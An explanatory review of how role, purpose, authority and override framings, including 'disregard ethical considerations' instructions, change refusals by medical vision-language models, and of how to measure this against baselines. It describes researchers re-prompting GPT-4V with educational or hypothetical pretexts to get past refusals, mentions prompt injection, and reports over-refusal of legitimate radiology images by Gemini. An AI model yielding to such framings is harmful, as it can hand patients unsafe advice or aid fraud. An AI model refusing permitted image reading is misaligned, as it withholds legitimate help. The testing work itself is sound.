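# Role framing and "disregard ethical considerations" instructions in medical vision models: how they affect refusals, and how to test and defend against them

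## What medical vision models are, what they refuse and what a framing is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A medical vision model is any VLM that people use on clinical images such as X-rays, CT slices, skin photographs or microscope slides, whether it is a general assistant or has had further training on medical data. Many of these models decline some medical requests, but users and researchers have found that they sometimes answer the same request when it comes with a different explanation. How much this matters depends on what the model withheld and what caused the refusal.

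### How an image becomes an answer

MedGemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, has the usual design. Its 4B version, which has four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), joins an image encoder to a language model. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes how this version processes a picture. Software resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, and the encoder, a network with 400 million parameters, turns it into 256 image tokens. Tokens are the units a language model works with; in text, each is a word or part of a word. The language model takes in the image tokens along with the tokens of the question, then writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all those before it.

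*Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025) writes a model's answer as $y = f(x; \theta)$, with $x = [x^v, x^t]$, where $x^v$ is the image, $x^t$ is the text and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The formula has no separate input for who is asking or why. If a user mentions an exam or a medical degree, that statement is part of $x^t$, like the question, and the model cannot verify it.

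The language model does not always make good use of the encoder's output. Developers usually train an encoder to match images to captions, using a second network to encode the captions. They then discard the caption network and feed the image features into a language model (*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026). *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedGemma's encoder with the full model on four sets of skin images. When both chose from the same list of diagnoses, the encoder alone beat the full model by 10.26 percentage points on average. On one set, Fitzpatrick17k, the encoder got 28.4% right and the full model 16.7%. When a model gives a vague reading, a tester therefore can't assume that it is withholding a diagnosis, because it may have been unable to make one.

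General-purpose VLMs take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output, but outsiders often know little about how they work. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed the design, size or training data of GPT-4. Google has disclosed more about the medical training that turned Gemma 3, a general model, into MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google tuned the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches of microscope slides. It then retrained the language model to work with the new encoder, and finally trained the model on medical questions and images. On unfamiliar data, MedGemma classified chest X-ray findings 15.5 to 18.1% better than the base model. The medical text included more than 180,000 questions from Indian entrance exams and about 9,000 in the style of the US licensing exam.

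None of the medical datasets Google lists for MedGemma is a collection of refusals, so the model's caution presumably comes from the general Gemma recipe or from the larger model whose answers it learned to imitate. Medical training makes a model better at reading scans but doesn't necessarily make it more careful.

### Where refusals come from

Developers can teach refusals by example. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, added a small set of example refusals to the training data for NV-Reason-CXR-3B, an open chest X-ray model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The examples paired ordinary photographs, CT and ultrasound images, trivia questions and random typing with a stock apology stating that the model specialises in chest X-rays. The researchers wanted to stop the model from inventing lung findings in pictures of other things.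 They did not include a category for harmful requests or intend the set to be comprehensive.

Refusals can also come from the operator, the company or hospital that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. A recipe app's operator can limit the model to cooking, and a hospital can limit it to explaining finished reports. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator) and the user, and then by guidelines that context alone is enough to change.

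Caution about medical advice is a developer-level rule. By default, the model should give information, leave definitive advice to licensed professionals and add a short disclaimer. A firm that sells software to radiologists can explicitly switch this caution off, but a patient using the finished product should not be able to. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the medical rule in either. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between instructions to its Claude models from Anthropic, operators and end users, and names medical advice as a subject on which it might issue extra guidelines.

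Separate software around the model can also refuse requests by screening the input, the output, or both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the model as one layer of a product that also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. An outsider who sees only the final text often cannot tell which layer stopped a request. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, had to exclude Google's Gemini 1.5 from their main experiments because its guardrails blocked radiology images altogether. If a filter that checks only the image was responsible, rewording the question would have made no difference. Rewording can affect a refusal that the language model itself writes, because the user's text helps to produce it.

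A downloaded open model has only the safeguards it learned in training. Google DeepMind states that it does not intend MedGemma's outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, but whoever deploys the model has to add any filter that enforces this.

### One chest X-ray, four answers

A patient might upload a chest X-ray to a model whose rules prohibit diagnosis and ask what the image means. The X-ray could show a small pneumothorax on the right (air between the lung and the chest wall), a little fluid around the same lung, and an enlarged heart, all findings that appear in a sample report from Myronenko and colleagues. The model could answer in at least four ways.

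1. It declines to interpret the film and sends the patient to a doctor. This is a refusal.
2. It remarks that the right side looks abnormal, mentions that such changes have many causes, and names none. This is a hedge.
3. It names all three findings as the diagnosis, then adds that it is not a licensed professional and that its reading cannot replace medical advice. This is compliance with a disclaimer.
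4. It names the findings and stops. This is plain compliance.

The labels depend on the rules. Inside a product whose operator has allowed image reading, the fourth answer is simply the service working.

Researchers define compliance and refusal slightly differently. In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) asked MedGemma text-only questions and coded a response as compliance whenever it contained the forbidden content, regardless of accuracy or disclaimers. A response that declined and referred the user to a clinician was a refusal, and everything else was a hedge. When the model warned that a blood thinner and a common painkiller are generally unsafe together, Buskila judged the advice clinically sound but coded it as compliance, because the rules barred the model from giving any verdict on drug combinations.

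Disclaimers should be counted separately from refusals. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They counted a disclaimer only if the response explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional and that its output was no substitute for one. Advice to see a doctor did not qualify, so the refusal in the first answer above could count as having no disclaimer. They report that the share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure should be treated with caution, because a plain average of the rates they give for each model that year is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray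 answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none.

A hedged answer can be the intended response rather than a failed refusal. OpenAI illustrates its medical rule with a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer gives the most likely cause, lists others and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptom is severe or frequent. The disapproved answer is a one-line diagnosis. A test that accepts only outright refusals would mark the approved answer as a failure. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its preferred style from refusal to what it calls "safe completion", which it expects to make answers more helpful near safety boundaries.

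### Kinds of framing

A framing is text around a request that changes its apparent purpose, speaker or rules but not the information the user wants. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) uses the word differently. It compares positively and negatively worded versions of patients' questions, which changes the question itself but not its purpose or speaker.

A purpose framing changes the apparent use of the answer. The user calls the request educational, theoretical or fictional, or says it is for research, homework or an exam. If that is true, nobody is about to treat a patient based on the reply, so a mistake seems less harmful.

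Role framing either assigns the model a profession, which suggests how it should answer, or claims one for the user, which suggests that the user can judge the answer. This is not suspicious in itself. In the tests for the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google's researchers gave general-purpose models a medical or radiology persona because it could improve their scores. A published accuracy test may therefore include role framing that nobody recognized as such, and the refusal rate in that test may not apply to the same model without a persona.

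In an authority framing, the user says a clinician has already approved the advice, so the model is asked to agree with advice rather than give it. Buskila attributed a deliberately unsafe claim to an absent doctor and counted compliance only when the model endorsed the claim, not when it just repeated it. Because the framing adds a claim that the bare question doesn't contain, the two prompts are not fully comparable.

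An override instruction is a direct order to ignore ethics, rules or prior knowledge, with no reason offered. OpenAI instructs its models not to let lower-level override instructions, moral pleas or attempts to impose a new persona change how they interpret higher-level rules. Buskila tried two bare orders on MedGemma and found no statistically clear effect, whereas the exam and authority framings did have one. Neither order mentioned ethics (one concerned the model's knowledge and the other demanded an answer), so the result applies to "disregard ethical considerations" only by analogy.

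Finally, a user can disguise the task by presenting a medical reading as something non-medical, so that rules about medical advice seem not to apply. The effect should depend on the model. The disguise might work on a general assistant, which is cautious about medical requests. It would, if anything, make NV-Reason-CXR-3B more likely to refuse, because that model learned to refuse whatever does not look like chest X-ray work.

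Real messages often combine these. For example, a claimed profession usually implies a purpose. A tester who wants to know which part changed the model's response has to vary one part at a time.

All of these come openly from the user. In prompt injection as Clusmann and colleagues studied it in medical images, a third party plants instructions in the material the model processes, and the user may never notice them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) applies the term "prompt injection" even to plausible false evidence.

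### Two things that "bypass" can mean

A report that a framing bypassed a medical model's safeguards can mean two quite different things. The model may have given an ordinary image reading that it had withheld out of caution, or it may have helped with a request that was harmful in itself. The standard example of a harmful request, from Xue and colleagues, is asking how to use a CT scan for insurance fraud.

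One way to tell the two kinds of refusal apart is to imagine a perfectly accurate answer. A cautious refusal protects a patient from a wrong or misunderstood reading, so it loses most of its purpose when the reading is right and the reader is a radiologist. With fraud, an accurate answer does more harm because it makes the fraud more effective. OpenAI's ranking of rules makes the same distinction. An operator can lift the caution about medical advice, but the root rules against physical harm and lawbreaking still apply to everyone. A truthful claim to be a doctor can therefore be a good reason for a model to read an X-ray, but no profession entitles a user to get help with fraud.

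A model can comply with most harmful requests while refusing few benign ones. Xue and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Med, an open medical VLM, on a benchmark of 660 medical images with both harmful and benign questions. Without any attack, the older version complied with 72.6% of the harmful questions and refused 2.1% of the benign ones, while the newer version complied with 61.5% and refused 3.0%. Because these models were so permissive without an attack, getting an ordinary image reading from them under a framing would not show that the framing had any effect. Gemini 1.5 had the opposite fault in Clusmann and colleagues' study. It showed over-refusal, which means declining a request that is legitimate and safe to answer, when its guardrails rejected legitimate radiology images.

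The boundary is not always clear, and "cautious" cases can be serious. Most of Buskila's questions were the kind that worried patients ask, about doses, diagnoses, treatments, drug combinations and whether to go to hospital. The wrong answers included an unsafe dose for an infant and agreement that a patient could stay at home during an emergency. Harmless questions can also be misclassified as unsafe. Xue and colleagues present as unsafe a query asking whether to prescribe antibiotics for every viral infection, to which the correct and helpful answer is no. Their scoring method looks for refusal words such as "sorry", so if a test set contained that question, a plain "no" would count as a successful attack.

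## Establishing what a model should refuse and how often it does

Before adding any framing, testers have to write down how the model should respond to each request, to define which answers count as failures. They then have to measure how the model responds to each request without framing. They need this baseline to tell whether the framing caused a failure.

### Finding the intended behaviour

Developers publish a good deal about medical use, but most of it tells customers what to do and doesn't specify what the model should write. This has been true since GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with image input. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that when medically trained testers asked the model about scans, it sometimes read an image correctly and sometimes got the same question wrong, and it could confuse the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not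 fit for any medical function. But the refusals it describes training into the model cover identifying people, guessing traits such as race, drawing unsupported conclusions about someone in a photograph and helping with illicit acts, not interpreting medical images, although users had already asked for diagnoses and treatment recommendations that summer. A user who got GPT-4V to read an X-ray was therefore ignoring OpenAI's advice, but had not necessarily bypassed a refusal.

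OpenAI's rules for customers used to be equally sweeping. An earlier version, quoted in Mondaq's *OpenAI's ChatGPT API*, prohibited using image input for any medical function and telling people that they have or do not have a health condition. By October 2025 the rule was narrower. Users could not seek tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*.

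OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November 2026, narrows the rule again, to people who build or offer tools that give others such advice. On its face, the clause no longer prohibits patients from asking ChatGPT about their own scans, but it does prohibit a company from selling automated readings with no clinician involved. It also forbids anyone to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. An operator who assigns the model a radiologist's role to improve its readings should therefore keep that role out of what patients see.

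OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add that the company does not intend any of its services for diagnosis or treatment. They also prohibit users of ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for medical organisations, from using it to analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces. Oddly, the consumer product has no such explicit ban, only the general statement. In either case the duty falls on the customer, and only a test can show whether the software declines when a doctor uploads a CT slice anyway.

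Google states that MedGemma is not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. According to *Health Care Without the Hospital*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their consumer health products as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Statements and terms like these limit the developer's liability, but they don't specify how a model should reply to a worried parent who sends a photograph of a rash.

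The closest thing to a specification is a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that covers both medical and financial advice. When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it declines for lack of a licence and then offers only generalities. The approved reply also gives no verdict, but it provides some general guidance and offers to look up the arguments on both sides. If the rule were applied to a scan, both a flat refusal and a bare diagnosis would violate it.

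A usable test plan uses such rules to set one expected response for each request in each setting. For example, if a member of the public sends a photograph of a mole to a general assistant, the expected response might be a description, the possible explanations and advice to have it examined. If a dermatologist sends the same photograph through a product whose operator has enabled image reading, the expected response is a reading. If either of them wants help using the picture for insurance fraud, the expected response is a refusal. The tester should set these expected responses before seeing any answers, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a surprising answer was a failure.

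OpenAI allows customers to evaluate and benchmark its models but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. A study of framings could count as permitted evaluation or prohibited testing, so an outside tester should get the company's agreement before starting.

### How often models decline without a framing

A small study of urology images comes close to a plain baseline because its prompts gave no patient history, role or purpose. In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots 16 images, four each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, and asked for the type of scan and the findings. They used the ordinary consumer websites between 1 and 10 May 2025. Gemini declined all 16 images, Copilot declined four, and ChatGPT and Grok answered every time.

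Each refusal was a content-policy message. The researchers then added a red arrow pointing to the main finding and asked a narrower question about it, and Gemini and Copilot declined the same images as before. This is consistent with a filter that reacts to the image, though two questions are too few to establish it. Medical risk does not explain Copilot's choices well, because Copilot declined an ultrasound of a normal bladder and an MRI of a kidney mass but read a CT of a kidney mass.

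Sixteen images cannot pin down a rate. If a model refuses none of $n$ independent requests, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

For $n = 16$ this is 19%, so ChatGPT and Grok could refuse almost one in five such images in the long run and still have refused none here. Copilot's four refusals are compatible with a refusal rate from about 10% to 50%. These intervals also don't account for the researchers' use of a convenience sample of images.

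In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating a patient's race or sex changes a model's dental recommendations. Between 5 and 8 March 2026, they sent 705 panoramic dental X-rays to three models through their APIs, the interfaces developers use to connect software to a model. They sent each X-ray with 12 versions of the patient's details, for a total of 8,460 calls per model. GPT-5.4 declined 227 calls (2.7%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined none.

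Every call behind these figures included a case history and a role framing, a standing instruction that assigned the model the role of an experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeon. The figures are therefore not true baselines, and the study doesn't show how often the same models would have declined an X-ray alone.

"Refusal" may be the wrong word here too. The models filled in a fixed form, and the researchers counted a refusal when a model ticked a box to indicate that it couldn't determine an answer. Saravi and colleagues call these content-policy refusals in one place, but their breakdown suggests uncertainty instead. GPT-5.4 ticked the box for 14.2% of calls where the dataset's experts had marked no disease on the X-ray, and for 0.1% of calls where deep decay was the main finding. A policy against reading dental X-rays would be unlikely to depend on how obvious the decay was. A model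 could also choose "uncertain" as its diagnosis, which the researchers did not count as a refusal.

A refusal rate of zero also doesn't show that a model is competent. When the form left race and sex unstated, Gemini named impacted teeth as the main diagnosis on 85.1% of the X-rays, and Claude named deep decay on 82.0% of the same set. The zeros are also less precise than they would be with 8,460 independent calls, because each X-ray appears 12 times with nearly identical text. If each X-ray is counted once, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 0.5% instead of 0.05%.

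Even small changes to the form may affect how often a model refuses. GPT-5.4 declined 4.0% of calls when the form had no fields for race and sex, 2.8% when the fields were marked as not stated, and 2.5% when they were filled in. The difference is not statistically significant ($p = 0.078$), but it is a good reason to keep everything except the framing identical between the baseline and the framed test.

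### Disclaimers and referrals

If a model almost never refuses, a tester can still measure whether it warns the user. In the best-known result of this kind, Sharma and colleagues reported that models from 2025 included disclaimers in their answers about medical images less often than models from 2023. They used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs, and asked each model, in a patient's words, what the image meant. They submitted every image to every model three times through an API with default settings.

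The years are the models' release years. The researchers ran all the tests between 27 February and 12 April 2025, so they compared generations of models under the same conditions rather than following one product over time. Comparing models from the same developer is more informative, because the 2025 average does not match the rates for individual models. The table gives the share of answers with an explicit disclaimer.

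| Model | Release year | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok Beta | 2023 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 57.2% | 54.1% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |

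OpenAI's and xAI's models stopped adding disclaimers. Anthropic's nearly stopped, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had added them to between 15% and 24% of answers in 2024. Google's models added them less often for mammograms and skin photographs but more often for chest X-rays.

Across the models, Sharma and colleagues also found more disclaimers on high-risk images than on low-risk ones ($p = 0.023$). GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added a disclaimer to 52% of its answers about the most suspicious category of mammogram, compared with 34% for mammograms overall. More accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers ($r = -0.64$), but accuracy may not be the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways.

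A later study seems to contradict the decline. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) put 227 real, text-only patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 5 July 2025 and collected 908 answers. The study rated each answer on a five-point scale from no disclaimer, through a general disclaimer, to urgent advice to see a professional. About 97% of the answers advised seeing a professional, and all four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions.

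Grok 3 appears in both studies and helps explain why their results conflict. Sharma and colleagues put 500 text questions to a separate set of models that included Grok 3, and it gave no disclaimers. In the study by Reis, 89% of its answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. The presence of an image therefore cannot explain the difference. The two studies used different questions, but the main reason is probably that Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* gives the same explanation for why its own figure, 99% on a broad definition, is higher than that of an earlier study of hepatitis B questions, in which ChatGPT gave disclaimers in 10.8% to 13.1% of answers.

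The results on urgency are consistent if disclaimers and referrals are counted separately. In the text tests by Sharma and colleagues, only 4.8% of answers about emergencies included an explicit disclaimer, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. Someone with crushing chest pain needs to hear "call an ambulance" more than "I am not a doctor", so the stronger referrals that Reis found are more useful. A weakness of that study is that GPT-4o graded most of the answers, including its own. Its agreement with two doctors ranged from 0.415 to 0.707, depending on which model had written the answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

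Disclaimer rates can differ widely even when studies define disclaimers similarly. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues used a similar definition, but the three GPT-4o versions of 2024 gave a disclaimer for at most 11.7% of mammograms. One reason may be that the questions in the hip study read as a parent's, since the typical disclaimer there refers to "your child's medical team". The type of image may also matter. Adding any image can have a large effect, since in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* disclaimers fell from 82.8% of answers on text tasks to 28% on image tasks.

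A model can omit a disclaimer without breaking its developer's rules. OpenAI accepts a recommendation to seek qualified help in place of a statement that the model is not a professional, so an answer with only a referral would meet OpenAI's rule, but Sharma and colleagues would count it as having no disclaimer. ChatGPT also displays a general reminder to check important facts, but this is separate from the model's answer and a test through an API would not detect it. It is best to record the disclaimer, the referral and the urgency of the referral in separate columns.

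### What the baseline leaves for a framing to change

Let $b$ be the share of requests that a model answers without a framing, and $f$ the share it answers with one. The effect of the framing is $f - b$, which can't be larger than $1 - b$. On the urology images, ChatGPT and Grok answered every request without a framing ($b = 1$), so no framing could have raised their share. A framing could have added at most 25 percentage points, or four images, for Copilot. For Gemini, which answered none of the requests without a framing, it could have added up to 100 points.

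Even if a model always answers, a framing might remove a disclaimer or turn a hedged answer into a firm diagnosis. Both effects are worth measuring, each against its own baseline, but they don't count as bypassed refusals.

Chance can also make a useless framing look effective. Suppose a model declines some requests half the time, at random. A tester asks each question once, keeps the ones the model declined and sends them again with a framing that does nothing. The model will answer about half of them, and the framing will seem to have worked. Yudovich and colleagues collected only one response per image for each question, so their data cannot show whether Copilot would have repeated its four refusals if asked the same thing again. Testers can avoid this error by sending every request several times without a framing and repeating those runs alongside the framed ones.

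Whether a model refuses may depend on how it is accessed as well as on which model it is. Yudovich and colleagues label the Gemini model that declined everything as version 1.5. A few weeks earlier, Sharma and colleagues had sent X-rays and mammograms to two Gemini 1.5 models through the API and obtained enough readings to analyze the accuracy of both. The consumer website that Yudovich and colleagues used may have had a filter that the API lacked. The models may also have differed, since Yudovich and colleagues did not record build numbers and could not reconstruct them afterwards. By March 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash was completing the form for every dental X-ray, but the version, the means of access, the images and the assigned role had all changed by then, and any of these changes could explain the different result.

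A model can change while its name stays the same. For mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o added disclaimers to 11.7% of answers, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none. Saravi and colleagues guarded against this by logging the exact identifier each API returned with every call, which for GPT-5.4 included a date. Reis lists a dated identifier for Claude but only "gpt-4o" for OpenAI's model, a name that has covered several versions.

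A change in the published rules is weak evidence that the model has changed. When OpenAI reworded its policy on licensed advice in October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT had stopped discussing medical questions. The company told CTV News that its terms on this had not changed, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported the same from Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI. A tester who had kept a set of unframed requests from September could have checked this in an afternoon by rerunning them. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so tests of anything released since then need a new baseline.

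## What happened when imaging researchers gave refusing models a reason to answer

Most researchers who reported that models refused to read scans were measuring how well the models read images, not studying refusals. They needed answers to score, so when a model declined, some asked again. Others added patient details or told the model that the exercise was educational, hypothetical or for research, and mentioned this briefly in their methods.

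Most of these studies tested GPT-4V between October 2023 and March 2024. OpenAI replaced that model long ago, so its refusal rates are a poor guide to current products. The studies are still worth reading closely, because it is easy to conclude from them that a stated purpose got the model to answer when it might have answered anyway.

### Asking again, then stating a purpose

Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues (2024), in *Revolution or risk?*, gave the fullest account of how they handled refusals. Radiologists at University Hospital Aachen chose 206 imaging studies with clear findings: 60 X-rays, 60 CT scans, 60 MRI scans and 26 angiograms, which show blood vessels. They uploaded one image from each study to the ChatGPT website twice, in separate chats, which produced 412 readings. In one chat they asked only for the most likely diagnosis. In the other they also gave the type of image, the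 patient's age and sex, and the complaint that led to the imaging.

GPT-4V refused 116 of 412 readings (28%). It refused 89 of 206 (43%) without clinical context and 27 of 206 (13%) with it. It refused X-rays most often (35%), followed by angiograms (29%), CT (27%) and MRI (23%).

The researchers responded to refusals in a fixed sequence. If GPT-4V declined because it was not a medical professional, they repeated the question and insisted on an answer. If it declined again, they said the question had an educational purpose. When the model instead listed many possible diagnoses, they asked it to pick one. By their account, one further prompt overcame 89 refusals, and two overcame another 27. Every reading ended in a diagnosis, but the first diagnosis was right in only 8% of readings without context and 29% with it.

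GPT-4V answered 72% of all readings at the first request. When the researchers repeated the 116 requests it had refused, it answered 89 of them (77%). On these figures, it answered all 27 of the rest once the researchers gave an educational purpose. Repeating a refused request worked about as well as making an average request for the first time, which suggests that chance played a large part in many of the refusals.

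If a third plain request, with no stated purpose, had also worked 77% of the time, it would have settled about 21 of the remaining 27 readings. The last step settled all 27, so it may have helped more than asking again would have. Even 21 may be too high, since the readings left after two refusals were probably the ones GPT-4V was most inclined to refuse.

However, the effect of stating the purpose cannot be separated from the effect of asking a third time, because the purpose always came last, after two requests and two refusals in the same chat. To separate them, the researchers would have had to split the twice-refused readings at random, repeating the plain question for one half and stating the purpose for the other. Even then, with 27 readings, they could have detected only a large difference.

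The 116 refusals split into 89 without context and 27 with it, and also into 89 that needed one further prompt and 27 that needed two. This match could be a coincidence, but that is unlikely, because the chance of a match would be under 1% if every possible second split were equally likely.

Another possibility is that these are the same readings. In that case, every refusal without context ended at the first repeat, and every refusal with context lasted until the researchers stated a purpose. The few readings refused despite the context could plausibly have been harder to obtain, but a perfect division would be surprising. The third possibility is that one pair of figures was copied in place of the other by mistake. The re-prompting figures would then be more likely to be wrong, because the context figures come with their own denominators. Huppertz and colleagues do not explain the match.

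The uncertainty matters most for the claim about framing, because the number of readings with a stated purpose depends on it. It does not affect the total of 116 or the final result of no refusals. If the published figure is right, 27 of 412 readings, or less than 7%, involved the educational framing.

### Clinical details instead of a pretext

The difference between 43% and 13% came from adding facts about the patient. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference without using any pretext. In *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, they compared PathChat, their assistant for reading tissue slides, with GPT-4V on 52 publicly available images. They queried GPT-4V through OpenAI's API in February 2024, asking it to choose from ten diagnoses, once with the image alone and once with a short clinical summary added. When GPT-4V refused, they resubmitted the same query,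 for up to three attempts in total.

| Study | Counted as answered | Without clinical details | With clinical details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huppertz and colleagues | At the first request | 117 of 206 (57%) | 179 of 206 (87%) |
| Lu and colleagues | Within three submissions | 28 of 52 (54%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |

Each team used the same images in both conditions, so differences between images cannot explain the result. Chance is also a poor explanation, even in the smaller study, where the 95% Wilson intervals do not overlap (41% to 67% without details and 79% to 96% with them).

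Huppertz and colleagues used the real patient's age, sex and complaint. For the PathChat test, a pathologist who already knew the diagnosis wrote a summary to fit it, inventing the patient's age, sex, symptoms and, where relevant, radiology findings. GPT-4V could not distinguish an invented history from a real one, so presumably it mattered only that the details were plausible.

Clinical details differ from a framing because they give the model new information about the case, not just a new purpose or speaker. They may still act partly like a framing, because a request that gives a patient's age, sex and complaint reads like a message from a clinician and so may imply a professional role the user hasn't stated.

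Another explanation is that the model could answer from the details themselves. Huppertz and colleagues took 47 images that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly only with context, and paired each with a normal image and the same context. The model recognised the normal image as normal in four cases. If it was working mainly from the text, it may have been answering a question about symptoms, which it was less likely to refuse than a question about a scan.

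Whichever explanation is right, clinical details can get a refusing model to answer, an effect often credited to a pretext. They do this even though they suggest that a real patient is involved, whereas hypothetical and educational framings suggest the opposite. Testers who compare a bare question with a framed one therefore need to check that the framed version doesn't also add details about the case.

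The retries in the PathChat test make its refusal rates look lower than a user would have experienced. Let $r_i$ be the chance that GPT-4V refuses image $i$ on a single submission. If the submissions are independent, the expected share of images refused three times running is the average of $r_i^3$. In the image-only condition that share was 24 of 52. Leaving sampling error aside, the refusal rate on a first submission, which is the average of $r_i$, must then lie between

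$$\frac{24}{52} \approx 0.46 \quad \text{and} \quad \left(\frac{24}{52}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.77.$$

The lower value applies if GPT-4V always refused some images and never refused the others, and the higher value applies if it was equally likely to refuse every image. With clinical details, the same calculation gives a range of 10% to 46%. A published refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many attempts they allowed.

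Results differed on how much asking again helps. In Aachen, Huppertz and colleagues stayed in the same chat and pressed for an answer, and one repeat settled 77% of refusals. Lu and colleagues resubmitted an identical query in the PathChat test, where 24 images without context were still unanswered after three submissions. The images, means of access and dates also differed. Pressing may have an effect of its own, which would be another reason not to credit the educational purpose that followed it.

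Lu and colleagues also asked GPT-4V 260 open-ended questions, and it refused 38 (15%) after up to three attempts. This rate is not comparable with the others because many of the questions were about treatment, risk factors or further tests and did not require an image.

### Framing as a routine part of the method

Other teams put a framing into every prompt from the start. Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*, tested whether GPT-4V classified tissue images better after seeing a few labelled examples. In early trials the model often refused to handle medical data. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, to present the cases as hypothetical, and added pairs of desired and undesired responses.

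They made both changes before the main experiments and report no refusal rate for either version, so their study cannot show which change helped. The sample responses are at least as plausible a cause as the hypothetical framing. The study's main finding is that GPT-4V can learn from examples in the prompt, such as how to recognise tumours, so it could also have learned to answer from examples of acceptable answers.

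Dehdab, Brendlin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4V in chest CT diagnostics*, similarly stated a research purpose in every prompt because ChatGPT had a policy of avoiding medical interpretation. They showed the model four slices from each of 60 chest CT scans, divided equally among COVID-19, lung cancer and normal lungs. The researchers had tried several prompts beforehand and chose the one that produced the most detailed and relevant reports, rather than the fewest refusals. They give no refusal counts and no results for a prompt without the stated purpose.

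Their prompt also changed the task. It asked GPT-4V to describe the visible features and then give two possible diagnoses, which is closer to what a cautious model might offer anyway than a single diagnosis is. Even if GPT-4V answered every time, the softer request could have been the reason.

In *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.6, an open model, to sort 972 magnified photographs of skin lesions into three diagnoses. They assigned the model the role of a dermatologist and claimed that the user was a student. They report that ChatGPT-4 tended to give neutral, nonspecific replies when asked directly, which is hedging more than refusal. They do not report how often this happened.

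The two roles always appeared together, and a student questioning a dermatologist also implies an educational purpose, so the effects of the model's role, the user's role and the purpose cannot be separated. The researchers list comparing different prompts as future work.

The "Null" counts in their results probably include more than refusals. Two annotators sorted each chatbot response into one of the three diagnoses or "Null", which the researchers do not define as a refusal. ChatGPT-4 had 18 Nulls and LLaVA-1.6 had 155. Model Derm, an ordinary image classifier tested for comparison, had 337, although such classifiers do not decline on policy grounds. It can name more than 130 conditions, so its Nulls were presumably diagnoses outside the three on offer. Some of the chatbots' Nulls may also have been other diagnoses.

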